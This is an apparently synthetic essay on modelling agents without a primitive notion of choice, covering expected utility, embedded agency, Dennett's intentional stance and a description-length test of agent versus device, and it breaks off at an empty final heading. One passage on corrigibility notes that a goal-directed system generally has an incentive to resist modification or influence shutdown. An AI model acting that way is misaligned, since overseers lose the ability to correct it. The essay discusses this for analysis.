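# Describing Agents Without a Primitive Notion of Choice

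## What choice does in the usual model of an agent

In the broadest sense, an agent is a being with the capacity to act. Philosophers usually add that an action is something the agent does intentionally, and the standard theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains intentional actions as caused by the agent's own mental states and events. Decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence mostly use a simpler model, in which an agent has a set of options and chooses one. Choice is a primitive notion in this model, which means the model uses it without defining it in other terms.

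Treating choice as a primitive does no harm for most purposes. It becomes awkward when the agent is a physical system like a person or a robot, because physical laws already fix what the system will do (or the probabilities), and a separate act of choosing has no obvious place. Some researchers therefore describe agents without such an act. They treat agency as a useful way to predict a system, a short description of its behaviour, or the result of a selection process. To judge whether any of these approaches works, we first need to know what choice contributes to the usual model.

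### The textbook model

The model has four parts. There are options, meaning the actions that the model treats as open to the agent. A map takes each option to the outcomes that might follow from it, with their probabilities. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Last comes an instruction to take the option with the highest expected utility, which for an option a is

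E(a) = Σₒ pₐ(o) · U(o),

where pₐ(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome.

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, use the example of a person deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8. Getting wet counts for −10 and exercise for +5, and she cares about nothing else. Walking is therefore worth −5 in the rain and +5 in the dry, so its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. The bus keeps her dry but gives her no exercise, so its utility is 0 and she should take it. If the chance of rain were 0.3, the expected utility of walking would be +2 and she should walk.

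The instruction leaves something undefined, because applying it requires the figure of −3, and calculating that figure requires supposing that she walks. Nothing in the model produces that supposition. The calculation has a line for walking and a line for the bus, but neither describes her habits, her nerves or anything else that will make her legs move, so the numbers would be the same even if she ignored the instruction.

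In a structural causal model, every variable has an equation that gives its value from its causes and some random noise. A causal game, as *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes it, is much the same, except that the decision variables have no equations. Instead, a decision-maker is "free to choose" a probability distribution over actions, given the information available. Once someone specifies a decision rule for each decision variable, the game becomes an ordinary causal model and one can compute the expected utility.

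An intervention, written do(a), is applied to one option at a time. It sets a variable from outside the causal model and cuts the variable's link to its usual causes. Pearl (2010), in *The Curse of Free-will and the Paradox of Inevitable Regret*, gives an example where cutting this link greatly changes the result. A lottery assigns 200 students to two schools, 100 to each, and half the students at each school pass the final exam. Another 200 students choose their own school, 100 for each, and all of them fail. (Perhaps each school neglects one subject and students choose the school that suits their strengths, but the exam requires both subjects.) A student who is observed to have chosen school A therefore has no chance of passing, but if her school is set to A by intervention, her chance is one half.

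We can even work out from the data what would have happened to a student who picked A if she had gone to B. Of the hundred students the lottery sent to B, about half would have picked B anyway, and those fail. The fifty who passed must be the ones who would have picked A, so she would have passed. Pearl then lets the students read the study. A student about to pick A switches to B, which makes her a student who picks B, and those fail too. Pearl answers that a student who acts on the data is no longer like the students in the study, so the data do not cover her. The experimenter is outside the students' decisions and can separate them from their causes, but a student thinking about her own school cannot do this.

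### An agent inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to illustrate the difficulty. Alexei plays a video game. He has a function from button presses to results, so he can consider each possible press and choose the one with the best result. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she reasons about and obeys the same laws. She has no such function. Her environment includes her, and which action she takes is "just another fact about the environment". Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for her to choose one that is better than the others.

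The trouble reaches the arithmetic. Suppose Emmy reads pₐ(o) as an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of o and a together divided by the probability of a. If she knows herself well enough to be sure that she will take the bus, the probability of walking is zero, and to evaluate walking she has to divide by it. (In the five-and-ten problem, self-knowledge of this kind can lead an agent to take the smaller of two banknotes.)

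A natural repair is to model the agent's actions together with everything else. Work on AIXI gives some idea of how well this works. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, weighs all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call it a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule that gives a system's output (or output probabilities) for every history of inputs. They study a variant, joint AIXI, which predicts actions and percepts together, as though the same rules produced both.

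The results for joint AIXI are mixed. In an environment that returns each action as the next percept, an adversary can pick a sequence of actions on which joint AIXI's predictions never converge to this very simple pattern. Whether joint AIXI would ever produce that sequence by itself is an open question. After a standard normalisation of the probabilities, the predictions do converge in every deterministic environment. The definition of joint AIXI matters more for choice than these theorems do, because the agent still compares the actions on a list and takes the maximum, rather than drawing its actions from the distribution it uses to predict them.

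*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further in this direction, with agents that learn to predict themselves and other agents jointly. This helps when two identical copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. Causal decision theory treats each copy's choice as an independent intervention, so both defect. If each copy instead counts its own act as evidence about what the other will do, both cooperate. The two analyses use the same options and utilities and differ only in how they interpret pₐ(o).

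### Three ways of leaving choice out

A choice-free description of a system does not assume, as an undefined starting point, that the system picks among options. One way to get such a description starts from prediction. In the intentional stance, philosopher Daniel Dennett's strategy, an observer predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give the observer the system's policy and ask which goals and beliefs would make that policy optimal. The agency is entirely in the observer's interpretation, and several interpretations may fit. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with such an interpretation. They note that someone must first separate a candidate system from the rest of a causally closed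 universe.

A related approach uses compression. If mentioning an objective shortens the description of what a system does, that is a reason to call the system an agent, and this doesn't require assuming that it could have done anything else. For example, "the quickest way to each passenger's destination" is much shorter than a complete list of the turns a taxi makes in a day. The approach is weak where behaviour is simple. Kenton and colleagues object that a single yes-or-no output leaves almost nothing to shorten.

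Another approach looks at how the system was made. Kenton and colleagues imagine altering a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will not adapt, but its designers would probably have built it differently had they known about the change. Similarly, most systems trained by reinforcement learning would pursue a different policy only after retraining. On this approach, the goal-directedness belongs largely to the process that made the system. When that process is human design, the account still relies on choice, because designers choose among blueprints. Natural selection and training algorithms are better candidates for a process that selects without choosing.

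### Input and output counterfactuals

A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps the heater off in a room at 22. If its sensor had read 17, it would have switched the heater on. This is an input counterfactual, a statement of what a system would have done if its input had been different. It can be worked out from the thermostat's rule, without imagining that the thermostat breaks that rule.

Suppose we want to know how warm the room would be an hour later if the thermostat had switched the heater on at a reading of 22. This calls for an output counterfactual, a statement of what would follow if the system produced an output it does not produce. The thermostat's rule can't provide this, because it excludes the case. We need a model of the room, and we also have to decide how the heater came to be switched on. If a relay has stuck, the heater keeps running and the room gets hot, but if someone has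 turned the dial up to 24, the room levels off near 24. The intervention do(on) is one convention for such cases, in which we change the switch and leave everything before it alone. The convention makes sense for a technician, who is actually outside the circuit.

A policy contains every input counterfactual (what the system would do given a different input) but no output counterfactuals (what would happen if the system produced a different output). McGregor and colleagues state that their observer knows how the system would behave under any number of input sequences, or at least has a model of it, which is already much more than anyone learns from watching. The observer needs another source of information about what the outputs would lead to.

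The difference matters when people want to use a description of an agent to evaluate actions the agent did not take, because they then need output counterfactuals directly. For example, whether taking the bus to campus was better than walking depends on what would have happened if the agent had walked.

Researchers may want to analyse corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown and not to influence whether either happens. Demski and Garrabrant list it among the open problems, since a system with goals generally has an incentive to resist modification. We can describe whether a machine stops when someone presses the shutdown button with an input counterfactual, which is what the machine would do given a different input. It is harder to say whether the machine influenced if the button was pressed, because influence seems to mean a difference from what would have happened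 had the machine produced some other output.

Rewards are numerical signals that are used to train a learning system, or that an observer infers from behaviour. Inferring them is the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, and McGregor and colleagues note that its methods generally take information about the environment as given. The methods need this information because behaviour is evidence of a preference only when compared with what the system passed up. A designer who sets a reward likewise scores outputs that the finished system may never produce.

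### Three questions for any account

Schwarz (2020) points out in *Objects of Choice* that we cannot predict what an agent will do from her beliefs and desires alone, even if we know them exactly. We also need to know her options. He identifies these options using a sense of "can" that requires no break in the laws of nature. A decision is available to an agent if she would make it given suitably different beliefs or desires, and she can do whatever an available decision would bring about. In this sense, a hiker at a junction can turn left or right, but a person falling out of a helicopter can do nothing about the fall.

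That still leaves the question of how to describe the options. Suppose you can eat a berry that is a blueberry but, for all you know, is a poisonous tutsan berry. If the list includes "eat a blueberry", the formula ignores the possibility of poison. If it includes "eat something" instead, it does not distinguish eating the berry from eating the cracker in your bag. Schwarz finds the existing proposals inadequate and recommends that the model include a primitive domain of option propositions. Schwarz worked through the problem carefully and still returned to a primitive, which is some evidence that the list is hard to derive.

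Conditional probability and intervention are two ways to determine the outcome of an alternative that does not happen. The twin prisoner's dilemma shows that they can lead to opposite choices. An account that uses neither needs another way to determine such outcomes; otherwise, it supplies only input counterfactuals.

The selection could come from a search inside the system, from the process that built the system, or only from an observer's preference for one description over another. If the only explanation is that the agent picks, choice is still primitive in that account, whatever terms it uses.

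An account can still use the word "choice" freely once it has defined it in other terms, just as defining temperature by the motion of molecules did not abolish temperature. Durham (2020), in *A Formal Model for Adaptive Free Choice in Complex Systems*, defines a free choice as a process that takes a system from one macrostate, a coarse-grained condition, to another. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from a different point, insisting in the discussion below his *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) that choosing does not require that another choice was physically possible. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”* locates "could" in a decision algorithm's inability to know its own output in advance. These definitions may be poor, but readers can examine them, which they cannot do when an account that is supposed to explain choice leaves it undefined.

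A definition can also be circular. In *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes explains causation in terms of deciding. On this account, one thing causes another if the first, when a person decides on it, gives her the right kind of evidence that the second will follow. Anyone who accepts this cannot also define deciding by interventions in a causal model without further argument.

*What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a post by the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, is a good test case because everything it describes is deterministic. A program has access to its own source code and that of the world containing it. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the program outputs A, the world yields utility U", and then outputs the A with the largest U. The alternatives are the outputs it finds theorems about, the theorems give their outcomes, and the program selects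 among them by comparing utilities. A commenter pointed out that a claim about what would have followed from an output the program does not produce has no clear meaning outside the algorithm.

Some authors think that an account of agency that leaves out options fails to capture agency. Adlam and colleagues require that an agent build a model of the world, use it to evaluate alternative actions, and reliably perform the best one. They accept that other fields need looser concepts, but theirs is the kind of agency people exercise when they deliberate. They cite experiments in which people's sense of agency was strongest when different actions led to different outcomes. This is evidence about human experience, and only indirectly about what an agent is. Their better argument is that a bare lookup table from situations to actions would need an entry for every combination of weather, timetable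 and goal, so a system that succeeds across many situations has to encode how the value of each action varies with the circumstances. If that is right, a capable agent represents alternatives whether or not we mention them when we describe it.

This view does not need choice as a primitive either. Adlam and colleagues define deliberation as copying the world-model once for each action and comparing the results, and they leave open whether the process is deterministic. This is a physical requirement for agency, and they argue that a purely quantum system could not meet it because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. A thermostat does not meet it either, so by their conditions it is not an agent, even if an observer can predict its behavior well by treating it as one.

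## Dennett's intentional stance and a formal version of it

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can make many reliable predictions about its behavior by assuming it has them. The test does not require the system to choose anything, and Dennett accepts that a thermostat passes, though only barely.

### How the prediction works

Dennett compares the intentional stance with two other strategies. From the physical stance, we predict a system's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that the system will work as designed. This is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, only the physical stance helps. We use the intentional stance when even the design stance is impractical.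 We decide to treat the system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

By default, the observer assumes the system believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. To attribute a false belief, the observer needs a special explanation, which usually contains many true beliefs.

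Suppose we hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with her husband. He is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. We can predict that a car will soon stop on the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who tracked every particle could predict this too, but he would have to calculate, among much else, how the car brakes five miles away to avoid a collision.

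The stance often narrows the possibilities without identifying a single one. A typical chess position has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. Chess is a favourable case, though, because the rules determine which moves are available. Dennett's recipe has steps for working out a system's beliefs and desires but none for working out what it can do. Schwarz pointed out this gap, which observers fill in everyday cases with their general knowledge of people and cars.

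### Why Dennett calls the patterns real

An obvious worry about the intentional stance is that it works on anything. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that the lectern is rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett replies that we gain nothing from this prediction, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and computers, however, the stance often gives predictions that we could not get in practice by any other method.

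Dennett denies that belief depends on how clever the observer is, though this reply seems to imply it, since a good enough physicist would not need the stance for people either. Observers are free to adopt the stance or not, he argues, but the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective". He imagines Martians who can predict every particle on Wall Street. They watch a broker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee the exact motion of his fingers on the dial. They still miss something if they do not see that he could have placed the order with countless other movements without changing what the market did next.

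These Martians miss an output counterfactual, one about movements that the broker did not make. Dennett relies on it to defend the reality of the pattern, but the intentional stance does not supply it. We get it from our knowledge of how stock exchanges work. The Martians could find it by rerunning their physics from a slightly different starting point, but they would have to decide which one to use.

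Ten years later, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a more general test, by which a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, it is shorter to write "ten black, ten white, and so on" and then list the exceptions.

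Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer who recognises the computer can predict its future by working out the best move, instead of calculating the state of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand generations. The prediction may be wrong, since the program may play badly. But the example shows that the stance can work on a system whose underlying rule fully determines what it does.

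Dennett accepts that two patterns can be equally real. Brown and Jones may have different accounts of what their acquaintance Ella believes and wants, and each may predict her well over the years, yet they may disagree on particular occasions, even over a matter of life and death. Each can dismiss his own failed predictions as noise, as Brown does when he wrongly predicts that Ella will order the steak. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which account gives her real beliefs. This should worry anyone who hopes to infer a person's goals from her behaviour, and the same problem arises when researchers try to infer rewards.

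Dennett first grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, then takes away most of their content. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As we give it a way to see people shivering, some geography and the job of buying fuel, there are fewer other jobs it could do without internal changes. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which it starts to represent the world. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a more definite standard. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different stimuli, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. The thermostat is a poor candidate for having beliefs by this standard, because one mechanical explanation covers all its switching.

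### Policies and attributed worlds

McGregor and colleagues replace Dennett's informal recipe with definitions. Their system has a finite set S of inputs, or sensor values, and a finite set A of outputs, or actions. They represent its behaviour as a transducer, which the companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) defines as a pair (p, t). Here p gives the probabilities of the next output, and t takes the output that occurred and the input that arrived and returns a new transducer for the steps that follow. Unrolling the transducer gives a table of output probabilities for every possible history. A policy is a transducer from S to A, and it contains no information about the system's internal workings.

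Suppose a lamp has a sensor that reads either "dark" or "light". The lamp is off at first. At each later step, it is on if the last reading was dark and off if it was light. This is the whole policy, and the theorist knows from the start what the lamp would do given any sequence of readings.

The function t, however, covers only outputs with a positive probability, because, as McGregor and colleagues explain, one cannot compute a conditional distribution for an output that never occurs. Emmy, the embedded agent, ran into the same division by zero when she tried to evaluate walking. The lamp's policy therefore has no entry for what the lamp would do after coming on in daylight, or for what would happen in the room.

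A second object, the teleo-environment, supplies the missing entries. It is a transducer from A to S × {⊥, ⊤}. It takes actions as inputs and returns sensor values, along with a signal for success (⊤) or no success (⊥) that the system does not receive. Since actions are its inputs, it needs an entry for every action in A, including any the system never takes.

A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of reaching success at least once. If a system's policy is optimal, the theorist may attribute to the system the belief that it lives in that environment and the goal of succeeding there. The attributed environment need not resemble the real one, which the framework leaves out. Any answer about what would have happened if the lamp had stayed off in the dark therefore describes the attributed environment, not the actual room.

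The formal version keeps most of the textbook model. The set A is the list of options, and the teleo-environment serves as both the outcome map and the utility function. The instruction to take the best option becomes a test that the theorist applies to a finished policy. She compares the lamp with other possible lamps, without having to suppose that this lamp could have behaved like one of them. The model no longer includes choice in the sense of picking, though someone still has to decide what counts as an output.

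The resulting beliefs can be strange. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once. With probability 0.9, it succeeds on its first step and enters world X. Otherwise, it fails and enters world Y. It cannot tell the worlds apart. On the next step, going left succeeds in X and going right succeeds in Y. Going right is optimal because it guarantees at least one success, while going left leaves the probability at 0.9. The system therefore acts as though it were sure it was in Y, although a Bayesian who knew the set-up would give Y a probability of only 0.1.

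McGregor and colleagues prove that an attribution remains permissible if the theorist updates it on what the system did and sensed, and on the supposition that success has not yet occurred, even if it has. They call this value-laden filtering. They also construct a second attribution, in which success can happen at most once. It gives each policy the same chance of success as the first attribution does, but updates in the ordinary Bayesian way. The same behaviour is therefore consistent with two different histories of belief.

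### A goal for every lamp

The framework is very permissive because every system is optimal for some teleo-environment. A trivial example is one in which success is certain whatever the system does, so no policy can do better than any other.

The more interesting teleo-environments have exactly one optimal policy, so the attributed goal and beliefs fully specify the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. A random policy amounts to a mixture of deterministic policies, and its chance of success is the weighted average of theirs. If that average is as high as possible, every policy in the mixture must reach it too, so the random policy is not the only optimal one.

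We can see why every deterministic policy qualifies by attributing the following world to the lamp. On each step, the sensor reads dark or light with equal probability, whatever the lamp does. If the lamp has followed its table up to and including the current step, success occurs on that step with probability ½. Once the lamp departs from the table, success never occurs again.

A lamp that follows the table for n steps has succeeded by then with probability 1 − (½)ⁿ, which tends to 1 as n grows. A lamp that departs from the table on the third step has had only two chances, so its probability of success is ¾. Even a lamp with a tiny probability of departing after one particular history succeeds with probability below 1, because that history can occur before the lamp has succeeded. The lamp's own policy is therefore the only optimal one.

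On this attribution, the lamp's goal is in effect to do exactly what it does, and it believes that doing anything else would make success permanently impossible. If we change the table, a faulty lamp that comes on in daylight gets an equally good attribution. We could also look for a more natural world in which the lamp wants people to see without wasting electricity. The two attributions differ on what would happen if the lamp stayed off in the dark (someone might trip, or success might become impossible). The lamp never stays off in the dark, so no record of its behaviour could decide between them.

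This is the same problem as Dennett's lectern, and McGregor and colleagues admit it. Their framework provides no way to judge which permissible attribution is better or more natural, although they doubt that the trivial one would ever be useful. Dennett excluded the lectern because the stance gave no new predictions, but that reply doesn't work here, because a theorist who already has the whole policy cannot gain predictions from any attribution. She needs some other standard, such as the length of the description or the work it saves.

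McGregor and colleagues think their results call into question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents, as a Bayesian comparison of agents and devices tries to do. The theorem still allows such a comparison, but it implies that the comparison needs a preference among attributions that the behaviour does not provide.

They suspect that limits on memory and computation might provide one. The link with determinism already fails when memory is limited. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver needs to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether he has passed one. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off at each exit with probability q, he succeeds with probability q(1 − q), which is highest when q is ½, so tossing a fair coin at each exit is the only optimal policy for a driver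 without memory.

Biehl and Virgo's earlier *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* sets a stricter standard, which also constrains the system's internal states. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem with rewards in which the agent sees only part of a changing hidden state. The theorist assigns each internal state of the system a belief about that hidden state. When an input moves the system to a new internal state, the new belief must be the one Bayes' theorem gives, and the system's outputs must be optimal given its beliefs. In this account, an agent is a system together with a POMDP that the system can be interpreted as solving.

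Biehl and Virgo require an interpretation to be consistent, whereas Dennett requires it to predict successfully. Consistency does not require the beliefs to be true. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its internal state influences the hidden world. Biehl and Virgo write that such "actions" remain "confined to the interpretation", which makes this an unusually clear case of options that belong to the description and not to the machine.

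### Does intentional explanation bring alternatives with it?

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the philosopher Christian List argues that an observer cannot take the intentional stance and leave choice out. He adopts the criterion from Dennett's *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), which counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system. For List, free will requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control over one's actions. He argues that intentional explanations already assume the alternatives, because they suppose that the agent has several options, evaluates them in the light of its goals and uses that evaluation to choose one. Political scientists who explain a vote, for example, assume that the voter could choose between parties. Questions about behaviour also tend to be contrastive, as when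 we ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction rather than stopping.

List argues that even a deterministic program may have alternatives, because possibility depends on the level of description. Many microscopic states of a computer correspond to the same high-level state, and they can lead to different actions. More than one action may therefore be possible given only the high-level state, even if the microscopic state allows just one.

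List is right that these explanations mention options, but this does not show that the system has them. In the formal version, the theorist compares the lamp's policy with every other policy. To do this, she needs a set of outputs and a view of what each would lead to, but the lamp need not be able to produce every output or follow any other policy.

The theorem about deterministic systems raises a further difficulty. When an attributed world and goal fully specify what a system does, the intentional explanation is as complete as it can be, but the system has no alternatives, because only one output is possible after each history. List could answer that an agent's high-level state is less detailed than its full history. For example, a voter who slightly prefers one party might vote either way, because the description leaves out her mood and the weather. But adding those details improves the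 explanation and removes the alternatives, which suggests that the alternatives came from leaving those details out.

List's discussion of Martin Luther points to a better defence. Dennett used Luther's "I can do no other" to argue that a free choice does not need alternatives. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but not without abandoning his values. This is close to Schwarz's sense of "can", because Luther would have recanted if his values had been different. Alternatives of this kind are compatible with determinism at every level. But defining choice through them explains it in other terms, so it does not support treating choice as a primitive.

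### How an act begins

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) object in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* that neither McGregor's work nor Biehl and Virgo's explains how an action starts. They argue that predicting behaviour is different from finding the mechanism that causes it. We can trace a movement back from the muscles to the motor neurons and then to the motor cortex, but we have no criterion for deciding where the agent began the act.

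Ohmura and colleagues call their alternative agent determinism. The system has a higher level with its own laws. This level changes its beliefs and desires in response to experience, and so sets new targets. Feedback control then adjusts the physical level to match, so a new target starts a new movement. Normally a higher-level property cannot change unless its physical base does. Ohmura and colleagues try to avoid this constraint by combining several higher-level functions in an order that the base does not determine. It is not obvious that this works for a real brain or robot, because something physical has to store the order, and a complete account of the base would presumably include it.

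They are right that a transducer cannot explain a mechanism, since it omits internal states by design. Dennett similarly conceded that we know how the strategy works but not yet how the machinery does. It is less clear that explaining behaviour requires a privileged starting point. We can explain the lamp's behaviour without one, by saying that a dark reading closes a circuit and the current flows.

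Ohmura and colleagues also complain that the stance gives beliefs no causal role. Dennett thinks a predictive pattern already is a causal power. He imagines a sign reading "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window, first in New York and then in Tokyo. The size of the crowd depends much more on what passers-by take the sign to mean than on the colour of its lettering. We can test this by changing the sign, which is an input, so we need not suppose that anyone could have acted differently on seeing the same sign. Ohmura and colleagues regard this kind of move as a redefinition that leaves their problem unsolved.

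### Situations nobody has observed

The stance has also come up in arguments about AI risk. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) proposed that people stop discussing whether AI systems will "be agents". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, mostly agreed but thought the post didn't stress enough how little the stance provides for alignment. The usual argument for extinction risk is that a deployed system will do something new and disastrous because it is an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" means only that the stance predicts the system well, and no case observed so far has involved human extinction, Shah sees no reason to expect the stance to keep predicting well in a case that does. He thinks the argument needs something else, such as details of the mechanism, extrapolation from trends or an analysis of what training tends to produce.

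jbkjr replied that we could require an intentional model to predict behaviour in new situations as well. That would take further assumptions about how the system works inside, but the stance would still explain what people mean by "agent". Shah agreed with this.

The formal version avoids the difficulty only because it takes the whole policy as given. Someone who has tested the lamp for a month may never have seen a thousand dark readings in a row. One lamp might stay on throughout such a run, while another might switch off after nine hundred readings to save its battery. Both fit the month's record, both are deterministic, and each has a teleo-environment that specifies it uniquely. To know in advance which lamp she has, the tester would have to look at the circuit or find out how it was built.

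## Agent or device: the shorter description of a moving object

An observer who can attribute a goal to every deterministic system needs a reason to prefer one attribution to another, or to make none. One possible way to decide is to describe the behaviour both as a set of fixed responses and as the pursuit of a goal, and keep the shorter description.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, introduced this method and tried it on a triangle moving around a maze. They call a system a device when they describe it directly by its responses to inputs, and an agent when they describe it by the function it optimises. Every physical system can be described both ways, but one description may be much more convenient. Newton's laws are the better description of a falling stone, because even if we supposed that it wants to reach the ground, we would still need them to explain why it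 follows a parabola. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, also only reacts to its input, but describing it mechanically takes a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

### Why a probability is a length

Orseau and colleagues compare probabilities instead of written descriptions. The two are interchangeable, as Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. Suppose we record the triangle's moves in binary, with no gaps between codewords. If "up" has the codeword 0, no other codeword can start with 0, so "up" uses half of the available space. A codeword of L bits uses a share of 2^(−L), and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. Neither can probabilities, so an outcome with probability P gets a codeword of −log₂ P bits, apart from rounding. For example, if the moves have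 probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 fit exactly.

A model that gave a high probability to what happened therefore provides a short record of it. Orseau and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give lengths in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). An observer who has no idea what the triangle will do gives each of the four moves a probability of ¼, so each move takes ln 4, or 1.39 nats, to record. Listing the moves takes the same length, and a model has found a pattern only if its record is shorter.

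The observer also has to fix the code before seeing the behaviour because, as Grünwald points out, anyone who has seen it can devise a code that represents the whole record as the single digit 1.

### The device mixture and the agent mixture

The maze contains walls and four balloons, one each in red, green, blue and magenta. A device senses only what is in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or one of the balloons) and which of four moves it made last. This gives 24 possible contexts, and a device is a table with a response for each. There are 4²⁴ such tables, or about 280 trillion, not counting those with partly random responses.

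Orseau and colleagues average over the devices instead of looking for the best one. The device mixture is

M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x),

where x is the sequence of inputs, y is the sequence of outputs, d(y | x) is the probability that device d gives to those outputs, and w_d is its weight before any evidence. In the maze, this average reduces to a simple rule. The first time the triangle meets a context, each move has a probability of ¼. If it has made the same move on all n earlier visits, the probability that it does so again is (n + 1)/(n + 4). Six identical responses in one context therefore have a joint probability of 1/84, compared with 1/4,096 for six blind guesses.

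The agent mixture, M_g, predicts moves from possible goals. For each balloon, the program sets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else, then calculates the value of every move from every square. An agent with that goal makes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The program averages over the four goals and all values of ε. If the triangle makes T moves without a mistake, the description length is at most ln 4 for identifying the balloon, plus ln(T + 1) for the unknown error rate, plus ln 2 each time two moves were equally good. For 20 moves without ties, the total is at most 4.4 nats, compared with 27.7 for listing the moves.

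The observer gives agents and devices equal odds at the start, and Bayes' theorem then yields

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)).

The odds of agent to device are M_g/M_d. If the agent description is shorter by g nats, these odds are e^g to 1.

### Five paths through the maze

The table gives the negative log likelihoods, which are the description lengths in nats.

| Path | Device | Agent |
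|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Changing balloons on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Listing 25 moves takes 34.7 nats. The device mixture cuts this by almost half for the circling triangle, because the triangle repeats a few reactions all the way round. The agent mixture takes more nats than the list, because circling is a poor way to reach any balloon.

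On the straight path, the agent description is shorter by 6.85 nats, which gives odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The method also tolerates considerable inefficiency. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the agent description was still shorter by 11.49 nats. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon is hard to reach, which offsets the detours.

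The figure of 30.30 for the triangle that changed balloons comes from an agent model that allows the goal to change, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. An agent model with one fixed goal gives a description length of 92.14, so an observer using it would have called the triangle a device. Allowing changes of goal is reasonable because people change their minds, and it adds little to the description length when no change occurs. But the triangle's path was the same in both cases, so the verdict depended on which agents the observer had thought to include.

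The random path has a 92% probability of coming from a device. This figure is misleading because the comparison allows only two answers, agent or device, and both mixtures need more nats to describe the path than the 138.6 it takes to list 100 moves. The device is favored only because its mixture needs slightly fewer nats than the agent's.

### Where the options come from

The verdict uses only the moves that the triangle made, but the agent model also requires the program to work out where other moves would lead. To find the best move from a square, the program considers what would follow from all four, including those the triangle never makes there. These are output counterfactuals, and the program gets them from a map of the maze that Orseau and colleagues supply. The device mixture doesn't need the map because it predicts moves from a table of reactions, without working out their consequences.

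The agent model therefore replaces the act of choosing with a calculation (take the largest of four values, with occasional errors) but keeps the list of options and the outcomes as inputs. The calculation need not happen inside the triangle, and in these experiments it cannot, because the experimenter steers the triangle along each path. Treating the triangle and the experimenter together as the real system would only move the boundary to get the desired answer.

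The problem is much easier when the observer is given the map. An observer who didn't know where the walls were couldn't tell whether a detour was a mistake or a sensible way round an obstacle.

Comparing description lengths helps rule out the empty attributions that the formal intentional stance permits. If a goal is certain to succeed whatever the system does, all moves are equally good and the agent model predicts each with a probability of ¼, which doesn't shorten the description. If the goal is to do exactly what a certain lamp does, its description has to contain the lamp's whole table, so it should be no shorter than the description of the lamp as a device. This works only if the observer gives less weight to longer goals. The problem doesn't arise in the maze, because Orseau and colleagues chose four sensible goals by hand.

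Kenton and colleagues raise a different problem: the criterion depends only on what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, the method may count it as an agent because it stops the water as well as possible, even though it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

### Moving the balloon

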